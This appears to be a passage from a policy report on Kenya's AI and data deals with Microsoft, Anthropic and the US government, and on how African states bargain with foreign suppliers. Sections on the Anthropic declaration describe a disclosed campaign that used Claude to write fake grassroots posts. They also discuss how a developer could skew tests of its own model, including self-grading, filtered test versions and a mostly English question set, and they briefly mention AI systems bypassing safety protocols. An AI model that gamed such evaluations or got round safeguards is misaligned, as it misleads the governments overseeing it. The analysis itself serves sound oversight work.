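Kenya is not known to have changed or delayed any rule to make the project cheaper. But reporters have concentrated on the payments and the electricity, so they might have missed a quietly postponed audit or energy rule. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) argues that lax regulation attracts data centres to countries like Kenya, but doesn't identify any rule the government relaxed for this one.

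The cloud policy comes closest to a possible example of the companies' influence, because Kenya did broadly what it had promised them. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy issued a first version on 11 December 2024, seven months after the pledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*. That version, the ministry's *Kenya Cloud Policy* (2024), defines the policy as a "cloud first and sovereignty policy" and lists easier cross-border data transmission among its purposes. The Cabinet approved the policy early in 2025, and it came into force that May.

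This is stronger evidence than there is for Nigeria, where Google recommended a cloud-first policy but no company is known to have been promised one. It still doesn't show that the deal caused the policy. Other countries already had similar policies, as the companies pointed out. The ministry also had good domestic reasons for the policy, since some Kenyan organisations were keeping their data on personal computers, and others had server rooms with unreliable connections and power surges. Drafts or minutes from before May 2024 would help show whether the ministry was already planning the policy.

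The final policy contains terms that a cloud company would be unlikely to have chosen. According to Bowmans' *Kenya* (2025), a law firm's summary, public bodies had 12 months to start prioritising cloud services, but top-secret data must stay in a dedicated government cloud in Kenya, and restricted data must also stay in the country. Cloud companies that serve the government need accreditation and must document where they hold data. The policy recommends exit clauses and open formats, and advises customers not to accept excessive penalties for ending a contract. That advice would be hard to reconcile with a large purchase commitment, which is designed to make leaving expensive.

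Other terms might have suited Microsoft. The policy favours government cloud providers based in Kenya, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the 2024 text defines them as organisations whose cloud services are tailored to public bodies. If the final version kept that definition, Microsoft might have qualified by running a data centre at Olkaria. The policy is therefore poor evidence that Kenya gave up oversight to get the project, though the companies may have influenced its timing or its preference for the cloud.

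### Electricity and money

Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. Tech Labari's *Kenya's $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* quotes him as saying that he hurried the paperwork, then learned that one data centre would need 1,000 megawatts when the country has 3,000. He said that switching it on would mean shutting off power to half the country.

His figure is for the full project. The first phase would have needed 100 megawatts, which is about 4% of the record peak demand of 2,444 megawatts that Kenya reached in January 2026 and about a tenth of Olkaria's output, using the figures in Thubron's *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*. That is still a lot of electricity. By November, peak demand had reached 2,549 megawatts, an increase slightly larger than the first phase, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya’s Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt* (2026). The rebuilt geothermal plant adds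 only about 18 megawatts. But a fertiliser plant at Olkaria's industrial park would need 165 megawatts of geothermal power, so a demand of 100 megawatts there is conceivable.

Ruto also had a reason to emphasise electricity, because he was using the data centre to justify a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure. In 2025 Semafor had treated geothermal power as the project's main strength and attributed much of the delay to the lack of a business case. Most likely, the limited supply of electricity made the full one-gigawatt data centre unrealistic, while the dispute over payments stopped the smaller first phase.

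Neither problem is unique to Kenya. Microsoft recently pulled out as the main customer of a data centre in Essex, England, after delays in the power connection pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s, according to CNA's *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK's Nscale, FT reports*. Electricity problems haven't deterred every investor in Kenya. A Greek company has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run without drawing any power from the national grid (Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*).

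Diplomatic support for the Olkaria project, which began partly as foreign policy, had also weakened. A White House official told Semafor in 2025 that the Trump administration was concentrating on the Gulf and Europe. The project then had to be commercially viable on its own.

### Why Kenya didn't give the guarantee

Microsoft had the backing of two foreign governments and an enthusiastic Kenyan president, but it didn't get the commitment it wanted. This suggests that a large provider cannot simply dictate terms to a poorer country. Kenya had other technology partners, which may have made it easier to hold out.

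But the obstacle seems to have been the price, and there is little sign that Kenya was defending its freedom to regulate. Bloomberg's sources said the government couldn't provide the guarantees, which suggests that a government with more money might have signed. Semafor points to Kenya's growing debt, protests over the cost of living and the election due in 2027.

The Treasury's role is partly encouraging. It had less to gain from a successful launch than the ICT ministry did, and it withheld its approval. But a finance ministry looks mainly at what a deal costs, and promising to postpone an audit rule doesn't affect the budget. The Treasury could therefore block an expensive guarantee but still let through a damaging regulatory concession.

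The absence of any known concession is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a purchase commitment puts most of its pressure on a state after it has signed and is paying for capacity it doesn't use. If the talks resume on a smaller scale, the terms of the contract will matter more than the size of the investment. If the government committed to buying only about as much capacity as it uses now, and payments stopped whenever a regulator suspended the service, it would have much less reason to go easy on Microsoft.

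## Kenya's agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and evaluation

On 22 September 2026, while President Ruto was in New York for the UN General Assembly, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on responsible AI. They announced no financial commitment. The declaration lists AI safety and evaluation among the areas of cooperation. Neither side mentioned those topics when Anthropic signed its memorandum with Rwanda. Anthropic may therefore help Kenya's government learn to test AI systems, including Anthropic's own.

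### What the two sides signed

Korir Sing'Oei, Kenya's principal secretary for foreign affairs, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of Beneficial Deployments, signed the declaration, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Neither signatory runs a testing programme. The declaration also covers skills, research, public services, education and health. It lets ministries and agencies develop their own programmes with Anthropic, which the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will coordinate. The parties announced no funding, computing power, tools or timetable, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026).

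Neither Kenya nor Anthropic seems to have published the agreement. Anthropic announced its Rwandan agreement itself, but apparently not this one, so the details come from the Kenyan press. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) quotes Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, on the part about evaluation, and the state broadcaster, KBC, describes that part in almost the same words. Both reports probably drew on the same official statement.

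The clauses on data are the most specific. Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection and cybersecurity, will govern any use of data in future programmes, and Kenya keeps its authority over public data. These terms are firmer than those of the 2024 package with Microsoft and G42, in which Kenya agreed to host other countries' data under those countries' laws. But the clauses seem to cover government data that Anthropic might handle. No report mentions who would own the questions or results of a safety test.

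Because the declaration is only a framework, the terms that matter for testing will probably appear in later agreements with individual ministries. The framework has no reported list of excluded agencies. Sofi, writing about Rwanda, asked what would happen when partnerships like this moved from health and education into law enforcement or surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance, so the company would at least have grounds to refuse that use.

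Evaluation seems to have entered the talks late, since the reports cited here don't list it among the topics discussed from June to early September. Thigo began discussions with Anthropic in June about Kenya's many languages, pandemic preparedness, food systems and learning, according to The Standard. In July he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) lists the priorities from that meeting as health, education, training for officials and research, with a general commitment to build safety into AI systems. On 3 September an Anthropic delegation discussed skills, small businesses, cybersecurity and pilot projects with John Tanui of the ICT ministry, according to Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic as Ruto leads UN delegation* (2026).

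It's unclear who added it. Kenya had an obvious reason to, because it has a seat in the international network of AI safety institutes but little capacity to test advanced models. Anthropic had a reason too, since it is already investing in independent evaluation with Accenture.

### The influence operation that Anthropic disclosed

Twelve days before the signing, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine covert attempts to influence public opinion around the world. In one, a person in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

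The same person also advertised Kenyan shops this way. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, but thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. Anthropic placed the operation in the lowest of six categories for reach because the posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

The case shows how much more a developer can know about such a campaign than a government does. A social network usually notices one when the posts are circulating, whereas the company whose model writes them can see the instructions beforehand. A Kenyan journalist might have spotted 50 suspiciously similar posts, but couldn't have read the request for them. A state testing laboratory could likewise establish that Claude will write fake grassroots posts, but not that somebody in Kenya was asking for them.

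Anthropic's view was incomplete too. It investigated only after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, so its own detection systems may have missed the campaign. It also acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation once the posts are live. Its account is unclear about who was responsible, since it says it removed "the organization behind" the account but also that it did not identify the organisation responsible. The first phrase may refer to a customer account and the second to a political sponsor. Outsiders can search for the hashtags Anthropic published, but they can't settle who was responsible without the company's records.

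Publishing the case was still good practice. While negotiating with the Kenyan government, Anthropic disclosed a campaign that praised one of that government's ministers. It could have left out such a small case without anybody noticing. Anthropic had also published findings involving Kenya before the talks began. An article in the AI Incident Database describes the company's 2025 finding about an influence network that promoted the interests of several countries, including Kenya.

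The disclosure was also easy for the company to make, because it didn't accuse the Kenyan state of anything. In the same report, Anthropic links another operation to United Arab Emirates officials, which suggests it is willing to accuse a government. Accusing a government that is also its partner would be harder.

### How a developer could shape tests of its own model

Thigo said the agreement would strengthen Kenya's capacity "to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies". Participating could mean that Kenyans design tests and publish the results, or that they supply Swahili speakers for tests that Anthropic designs.

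A Kenyan team could measure how often Claude will write fake grassroots posts by sending it a set of requests, grading the answers and reporting the share in which it complied. In an invented example, Claude complies with 5% of the requests in English and 25% of those in Swahili.

| Invented case: language of the requests | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| All English | 5% |
| 90% English, 10% Swahili | 7% |
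| Half English, half Swahili | 15% |
| All Swahili | 25% |

All four results are accurate, but a minister who reads "7%" will worry much less than one who reads "25%". Anthropic could produce the lower figure without meaning to mislead anyone if it supplied a ready-made set of mostly English questions. The Kenyan team could prevent this by choosing the mix of languages before seeing any answers and reporting each language separately.

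Training affects what evaluators look for. Anthropic has probably seen more misuse of its models than any ministry has, so its staff would have a lot to teach. But they would naturally teach the dangers that the company already studies, and a course on cyberattacks would not much help an official check whether a lending system excludes informal workers. Training can also affect how evaluators grade answers. Testers often use a language model for this because people are slow and expensive. If the Kenyan team learned to use Claude to grade Claude's own answers, the same fault could lead the model to give a bad answer and then mark it as good. Having people grade a sample of the answers, and a rival model grade the rest, would reduce this risk.

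Access is harder to arrange because Anthropic's detection systems look for customers who order political posts in bulk, and an evaluator doing the same from an ordinary account would look like the person the company banned. The team would therefore need permission, so Anthropic would know about the test in advance and could provide a model or settings that behave better than the public version. There's no sign that Anthropic would do this, but a good agreement would let the team repeat some of the questions from accounts the company can't identify, so that the evaluation doesn't rely on trust.

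Anthropic would also have a fair reason to ask for a delay before publication, because publishing a way around Claude's safeguards would help the next operator. A fixed period for repairs would address that concern. A right to approve the report would give the company much more control, since it could withhold results that were merely embarrassing. Press accounts of the declaration don't mention publication.

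Anthropic has a commercial stake in how Claude performs in Kenyan government tests. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies (2026), a cloud and internet provider in Africa, announced that it could resell access to Claude across the continent. A poor result might put off customers in other African countries as well as in Kenya.

The Kenyan government could be just as reluctant to publish. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) accuses the authorities of a sustained campaign of technology-facilitated violence against young protesters between June 2024 and July 2025. A test of whether Claude writes pro-government propaganda might embarrass both parties to the declaration, so they are unlikely to choose it. Ministries that adopt Claude will also operate the systems being tested, so an independent evaluation would need a body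 outside both Anthropic and those ministries, such as a university or the data-protection commissioner.

### Tests that need the developer's help

Kenya could avoid most of these conflicts by refusing Anthropic's help, but it would lose some of the most useful tests. Developers put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and evaluators sometimes need to switch them off to find out what the model could do for somebody who got past them. Only the developer can provide a model without these filters, or give evaluators access before its release, when faults are easiest to fix.

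| What Kenya might want to know | Is an ordinary paid account enough? | What only Anthropic can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does Claude give safe medical advice in Swahili? | Usually | Nothing essential |
| Will Claude write fake political posts in bulk? | Only for a small test | Permission, and a promise not to ban the account |
| What could Claude do without its filters? | No | A version with the filters off |
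| Does the next model have new faults? | No | Access before release |
| How often do people in Kenya misuse Claude? | No | Records of use, within the limits of privacy law |

The last row, on information about misuse, may matter most before the 2027 election. Neither side has announced that Kenya will receive this information. Giving it to the government would also be risky, because any ruling party would be interested in a record of who uses Claude for politics. Anthropic could instead publish regular totals, or share details of confirmed operations with an independent election monitor.

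The government can arrange these tests separately. A Kenyan university could run the medical test on its own budget, without Anthropic's help. The government could then negotiate access for the tests that require it. If the company later withdrew, Kenya would lose those tests but keep the evaluators and methods for the rest.

### Kenya's other safety positions that month

The declaration with Anthropic was one of several moves Kenya made on AI safety in September. On 17 September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that the country was working on a safety declaration with others, including Australia and the United Kingdom, and was particularly concerned about protecting children. On 21 September, according to Radio Generation, Ruto signed a statement urging governments to work together more closely to oversee advanced AI. Leaders and officials from 20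 countries backed it, citing the speed of development and recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed safety protocols. The leaders of Canada, Australia, South Africa and the Netherlands also signed. Kenya signed the declaration with Anthropic on 22 September.

The UN General Assembly brought everyone to New York in the same week, which is a simpler explanation for this timing than the company having influenced Kenya's position. Anthropic's talks with Kenya also can't explain why the other governments supported the statement.

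Kenya was interested in AI safety before its talks with Anthropic. In April 2024, it agreed to cooperate with the US Department of Commerce on AI safety, with support from the US AI Safety Institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Ambassador Thigo later represented Kenya at the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes.

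Kelly was the first director of the US institute before she joined Anthropic. Some of the Kenyan government's ideas about testing may therefore have come from American officials, one of whom now works for a company with an interest in the tests. That would also be outside influence, though it would have begun before Anthropic was involved.

Shared views explain part of the overlap. Capital FM has reported that the United States rejected pleas from OpenAI and Anthropic for global AI standards, so Anthropic and the leaders at the UN wanted broadly similar things. Overlap is weak evidence of influence when a company and a government already agree, so it is more useful to look at subjects on which they might differ. Protecting children is central to Kenya's work with Australia and the UK but isn't among the areas announced with Anthropic, which suggests that Kenya didn't simply take its safety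 agenda from the company.

Kenya also had some bargaining power. Munga (2026) argued in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* that the American government needs strategic relationships with emerging African markets, starting with Kenya. The Kenyan government also partners with other technology companies. On this evidence, the September positions look mostly like Kenya's own diplomacy, which happened to fit the views of its partner Anthropic.

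Kenya's policy on AI and emerging technologies, which the government is still drafting, will be a better test of outside influence. Tanui described the drafting to Anthropic's delegation at the meeting on 3 September. If an early draft required independent evaluation of AI systems in public services and a later one accepted the developer's own tests, there would be good reason to ask why the requirement had changed.

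### Developments since October

By the start of December, neither side appeared to have announced a pilot, a test or a training course under the declaration. On 10 November the Dutch government published the text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a joint statement whose signatories agree that no state or company can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. This may be the declaration that Kenya was working on in September, but neither this nor a Kenyan signature is confirmed.

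Kenya may also get computing power from a source that doesn't sell Claude. At a meeting in Brussels on 23 and 24 November, the European Union and Kenya agreed to explore an open-access computing facility for Kenyan start-ups, small businesses and research institutions, according to iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks*. They announced no funding or timetable. If the facility is built, a university in Nairobi could use it to test open models without asking a developer for credits, but the university would still need access through Anthropic or a reseller to test Claude.

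## Governments that refused terms, changed partners or built their own capacity

A government has bargaining power with a foreign supporter if it can do without the support, get it elsewhere or do the work itself. The clearest example comes from health aid rather than AI. Since late 2025 the United States has offered African governments money for their health systems and asked many of them to share disease samples and health data in return. Ghana rejected such an agreement. Nigeria signed one in December 2025, and Zambia signed one in October 2026 after negotiating changes, although Rest of World reported that all three countries had rejected them.

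### Health aid in exchange for data

The agreements replace USAID funding. By 8 October 2026 the State Department had signed 36 of them, worth $16.1 billion in American assistance, according to the press release in allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*. They raise questions that also apply to any AI partnership with a health ministry, such as who may use the data and what happens to it when the partnership ends.

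*Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) describes the usual terms on samples, which at least nine African countries have accepted. When Washington asks for samples and data on a new disease that could cause an epidemic, a country has five days to respond. Washington may pass them to as many as ten American organisations that develop tests and treatments. The supplying country is not guaranteed any benefit. It would have to pay for any resulting treatment, and American domestic needs would come first.

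| Country | American money on offer | Main terms in dispute | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | $109 million over five years | Access to health data, medicines exempt from local checks | Refused, then received a revised offer |
| Nigeria | About $2.08 billion, 2026–2030 | Samples within five days, an unpublished annex on data | Signed in December 2025, now facing a court challenge |
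| Zambia | $1.52 billion over five years in the final deal | Samples, patient records, a link to minerals | Signed in October 2026 after changes |
| Zimbabwe | $367 million over five years | Samples and epidemiological data | Refused, and lost all American health funding |

Ghana rejected a US health deal after negotiations that included its Data Protection Commission. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who runs the commission, explained the refusal in the Associated Press article *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* (2026). He said up to ten American organisations would have had access to the country's health data, dashboards, reporting tools and data models. They would have notified Ghana of what they were doing without needing its approval. The US Embassy replied that it wanted only aggregate data that identified nobody. Kavaarpuo mentioned an exception that allowed individuals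 to be identified where necessary, so the two sides may have been describing different parts of the same text.

President John Mahama also objected that Ghana's medicines regulator would have had no right to inspect products that arrived under the deal, according to Daily Trust's *Nigeria-U.S. Health Deal Under Scrutiny*. His cabinet rejected the deal.

Ghana gave up relatively little by refusing. The offer was worth about $22 million a year, whereas the country had received $96 million in American health aid in 2024, according to Pulse Ghana's *Ghana rejects health deal with US over concerns about sharing sensitive data*. Washington then asked for more talks and sent a revised memorandum, which the health ministry was reviewing in October (*Gov’t reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection*, 2026). Other relations don't seem to have suffered much. Mensah-Tsotorme's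 *Ablakwa bids farewell to acting US Ambassador Rolf Olson* reports that in November Ghana's foreign minister was celebrating special treatment on US tariffs and the end of US visa restrictions. Some of those gains may predate the refusal.

Zambia had far more to lose, because PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, paid for 84% of its HIV work in 2024 (Cullinan, *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*, 2026). A draft of the health deal that Reuters saw would have required Zambia to share data for ten years. It would also have ended the funding if the two governments failed to agree by 1 April on a second pact, which three sources told Reuters concerned mining (TimesLIVE, *Zambia pushes back on US health funding deal to protect interests*, 2026). The American ambassador called the suggestion that Washington would withhold life-saving aid to get minerals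 "patently false". But Cullinan quotes a leaked State Department memo that recommended showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale".

Zambia still got changes to the health deal. Its health minister, Roma Chilengi, said the final text contains no duty to send samples and no sharing of individual patient records. The minerals agreement is now being negotiated separately. Zambia did sign a data-sharing deal on the same day, so headlines about the removal of the data terms slightly overstate the change. Chilengi said the data-sharing deal covers only the information needed to monitor the programmes the money pays for, according to *Zambia signs US health deal after disputes over data-sharing*, a BBC report in MyJoyOnline.

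It's unclear whether Zambia lost money by holding out. Africanews' *Zambia says US health funding talks stalled over minerals, data terms* (2026) puts the earlier offer at $2 billion, but also reports that annual payments would fall from $320 million to $112 million by 2030. If they fell steadily, they would total about $1.1 billion, which matches the draft that Reuters saw. The final $1.52 billion is a quarter less than the $2 billion figure but well above the $1.1 billion one. Zambia's own contribution rose from about $340 million in the draft to $975 million.

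Zimbabwe ended its health aid negotiations with the United States instead of asking for new terms. Its government objected that it would supply the raw materials for research with no assurance of getting any resulting vaccines or treatments. The United States announced in February that it would wind down its health aid, and *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the last of it would stop at the end of September. American-supported programmes had been treating 1.2 million Zimbabweans for HIV (Associated Press, *US to end health aid to Zimbabwe after funding talks collapse*, 2026). Namibia also rejected some of the clauses, according to local media that Zimba cites. Washington is phasing out its HIV funding there, though neither government has publicly connected the two.

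The two countries that refused specific terms but kept negotiating received new offers, while Zimbabwe, which ended talks, lost everything under negotiation. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Zambia's copper and cobalt gave Washington a separate reason to reach an agreement. But Zimbabwe's experience will make funders' threats to withdraw more believable in later negotiations.

### What Nigeria accepted

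Ending an agreement may not undo all of its effects. *Inside Nigeria-U.S. Health Deal*, a review of the signed documents by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, found that Nigeria can end the agreement on samples but can't stop Washington from using the ones it already has. An appendix on sharing health data contains only the words "See attachment" and a marking that forbids public release.

Nigeria also promised to spend about $3 billion more of its own money on health, and it could lose aid if it falls short. In an example from the memorandum, Nigeria increases its health spending in 2030 by $720 million instead of the planned $845 million, and the United States may then cut its aid by $100 million. With that cut, the health system would have $225 million less than planned.

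The health minister, Muhammad Ali Pate, defends the agreement in *Nigeria's Health Partnership With United States* (2026), arguing that the memorandum isn't legally binding, that Nigerian law applies, and that the money Nigeria promised stays in Nigeria. This is a fair defence of the memorandum, but it is less convincing for the separate agreement on samples, which entered into force in January 2026 and has firmer wording. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le Nigeria accepte un accord sanitaire américain* (2026) reports a legal challenge in Abuja.

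After a legal challenge, Kenya's High Court suspended a $2.5 billion health agreement with the United States in December 2025, relying partly on the country's data-protection and digital-health laws, according to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The State Department still listed Kenya as a signatory in October. The article argues that African governments, more than 40 of which have data laws, should use them to renegotiate terms. Such laws can also apply to AI companies that handle patients' records.

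Refusing an AI company should be easier than refusing PEPFAR, because a ministry that gives up free credits may lose time and money but doesn't have to find HIV drugs for a million people the following month.

### When a second supplier helps

Kenya has talked to many potential AI and computing partners besides Microsoft and Anthropic. A local data-centre company, iXAfrica, is working with Oracle on what would be the country's first public cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company uses to serve nearby customers. Kenya also has an AI partnership with Italy and India, and is exploring the computing facility with the European Union.

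This range of partners protects Kenya only if they can replace one another. Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on one company's cloud and uses another company's model, and each company independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the chatbot needs both companies, the chance of losing it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, almost twice the risk of relying on one company for everything. If either company could provide both services, the clinic would lose the chatbot only if both withdrew, and the chance would fall to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

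These invented figures hold only if the two companies' decisions are unrelated. A single order from Washington could force two American companies to stop. If the chance of such an order were 5% a year, the risk of losing both would rise from 1% to about 6%, and a third American company would only reduce it to a little over 5%.

Most of Kenya's partners provide different things. Anthropic, for example, offers models and training, and the European facility would offer computing for researchers. But Oracle and Microsoft both sell cloud services, so if the Oracle region opens, the government will have an alternative the next time Microsoft asks it to commit to buying capacity.

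A rival company is also useful only if the ministry can switch to it. Staying ready to switch costs money before anything has gone wrong, so a ministry with a small budget may sign agreements with five companies and still be unable to leave any of them.

In a speech during the dispute over the health deal, Ghana's digital minister, Sam George, said that Google and Amazon Web Services had sent him agreements promising that Ghana would keep control of its data. He called such promises "a mirage" because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad (*Let's think about how we sign these agreements*, 2026). Switching from Google to Amazon wouldn't solve this problem. Another article in Lawfare calls the "sovereign cloud" services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google disingenuous, and argues that these companies shape cybersecurity and data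 rules in developing countries through their market reach.

### Chinese suppliers and the proposed US–Kenya deal

Chinese companies are the main alternative that the US government doesn't control. Munga describes China as the dominant player in Africa's digital infrastructure. China pledged $50 billion to the continent at a summit in 2024. The pledge included 20 digital infrastructure projects and a centre for cooperation on digital technology, but most of the money isn't for AI.

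Using a Chinese supplier reduces the risk that one American decision cuts off a government's entire supply. But a Chinese supplier can be just as hard to leave as an American one, as countries with Huawei telephone networks have found, and it may deter American partners, as G42's ties with Huawei reportedly did.

Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa gain some bargaining power from the rivalry between the United States and China. Munga notes that American analysts regard all four as "swing states" that could adopt mainly American or mainly Chinese AI technology. She proposes that the United States offer Kenya a Technology Prosperity Deal, like the bilateral agreements the United States already has with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

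Her proposal comes from a think tank, but it gives a good idea of what Washington would want. She writes that American leadership in AI depends on allies who share US technology values and infrastructure standards, and warns that delay could let competing technologies become entrenched in Africa. An American negotiator would therefore probably want Kenya to build on American standards and buy less from China. Kenya might get investment and better access to technology in return. But Washington has reason to make an offer partly because Kenya can turn to China, so a deal that closed off that option would weaken Kenya in the next negotiation.

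Kenya could also insist on separating health from technology in its negotiations with the United States, as Zambia did with health and minerals. Kenya has a large US health agreement too, and if the two negotiations became linked, officials might accept weak terms on AI to protect HIV treatment.

### Building capacity at home

In draft policies, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat, but they don't demand complete independence. According to Rest of World, the governments want more control over the terms of their dealings with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. South Africa, which is richer, came to the same conclusion in its own draft. It withdrew that draft in April because AI tools used to help write it had invented citations, though this doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

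Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, has opened an AI data centre in South Africa that Rest of World calls Africa's first "AI factory". It lets customers run models without sending their data to America or Europe. But Nvidia, which supplied the hardware, is one of the four companies that governments worry about, and American export rules apply to its advanced chips. A Kenyan ministry's data would still be held abroad, under South African law. Cassava also resells access to Claude, so its customers may still use an American model.

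India's government subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers, who apply through a government scheme. Private companies own and run the processors, most of them made by Nvidia. Indian officials, rather than foreign companies, now decide who gets cheap computing. This suits a university that wants to train a model in Tamil, but a researcher who wants to audit a government welfare system would have to ask the same government for computing power, and might prefer to ask a foreign foundation.

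| Arrangement | Dependence that it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava's data centre | On data centres outside Africa | On Nvidia's chips and, for most customers, on another country's law |
| India's subsidised computing | On foreign companies' choice of whom to help | On imported chips and the government's choice of users |
| State data centre with an outside manager | On a foreign owner | On the manager's staff and software |
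| Local storage with processing abroad | On foreign storage | On the company that processes the data |
| Oracle's planned region in Kenya | On distant data centres | On Oracle's software and prices, and on American law |

Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute told a conference in India that some North African countries had built their own data centres and then hired outside companies to manage them, which risked technical lock-in. Running a data centre is harder than building one, because a government can build it once but must recruit and keep engineers every year.

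Some dependence is also hard to measure. Adeola Bojuwoye, who works in Nigeria for the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance, said that many projects, including the Nigerian company Awarri's, haven't disclosed what infrastructure they run on. A government could choose a local supplier and later find that the supplier rents its infrastructure from Google.

### Safeguards for recipients

Disclosure works best before anyone signs. In Zambia, a draft leaked months before the signing, campaigners attacked the data terms, and the final version left out the worst of them. The campaigners may not deserve all the credit, because the government was also asking for revisions. In Nigeria, most of the scrutiny came after Mahama's remarks in September 2026, nine months after the signing, when changing the terms would have meant reopening the agreement. Publishing a draft a month before signing would take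 a ministry almost no money or effort. Negotiators reasonably fear that publicity will make both sides less willing to compromise, but they could publish the terms on data, price and exit and keep their bargaining notes private.

Nigeria set the best example for policy documents by naming the sponsors and contributors behind its AI strategy, though a record of who wrote which passage would have been more useful.

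An exit clause that looks generous can still give a government too little time to retrieve its data. A presentation for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a state that has 90 days to retrieve 1.2 petabytes after a contract ends. Moving that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 111 days, so about a fifth of it would not have been transferred by the deadline. The transfer fees alone would be $108,000. The presentation calls this a case study but doesn't identify the state, so it's best read as an illustration, though the arithmetic is right. A government that did this calculation before signing could fix the problem by negotiating a longer deadline or arranging a connection twice as fast.

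Kenya's cloud policy only advises public bodies to use exit clauses and open formats, and there is no public example of one leaving a provider under such a clause. Nigeria's agreement on samples shows that leaving a partner offers limited protection for data. A hospital can move its records to a new provider, but it can't undo what the old one has already learned from them. Contracts therefore need to restrict how a partner may use data from the start, as well as set the terms for leaving.

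Independent public bodies were important in two of the health disputes. Ghana's data regulator helped identify the problem, and Kenya's High Court stopped an agreement that ministers had already signed. Funding such bodies from taxes protects them from donors, but not from a finance minister who wants the donor's money. A budget that parliament sets several years in advance would help protect them from both. The World Health Organization has reduced its reliance on earmarked money by raising its members' dues, but this took years of negotiation, and a data regulator in a country with heavy debts may wait longer for secure funding.

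Pooled funding is supposed to stop any one donor from choosing the agenda. Nigeria has tried a version of it in health, where Pate says the government and its partners now follow "one plan, one budget and one report". But the American agreement reserves about 10% of its money for faith-based health providers, and the US government has presented this as support for Christian ones. A large enough donor can therefore join a common plan and still keep its own priorities. A pool for AI oversight would need a rule against earmarking, and a board on which neither AI companies nor any single government had a majority. It could also pay for audits of systems its donors had funded.

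African governments could pool their bargaining as well as their money. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO and demanded fair access to vaccines. Four years later WHO members adopted common rules that linked the sharing of flu viruses to access to vaccines and other benefits. But governments negotiated the American health agreements individually, even though the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had "huge concerns" about the data terms.

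Computing has the same difficulty. A $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali in April 2025, is supposed to pay for infrastructure, training and start-ups, including 12,000 Nvidia processors for data centres in five countries. Buying together might get a better price, but it would leave all five countries dependent on one chip company. Hilda Barasa, a Kenya-based adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, favours a regional approach because no single country has enough work to justify building alone. She also thinks people underestimate how much effort coordination takes, and that effort gives each government a reason to make its own deal.

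Ghana is trying to organise some of this cooperation. On 3 December 2026 Mahama asked the signatories of the Accra Reset, a set of pledges on development finance, health and skills, to agree within 60 days on how to carry them out. One pledge is to strengthen governments' ability to negotiate fairer international agreements. According to The Rio Times' *Ghana Gives Reform Pact Signers 60 Days* (2026), the presidency has not announced a cost or an agreed plan.
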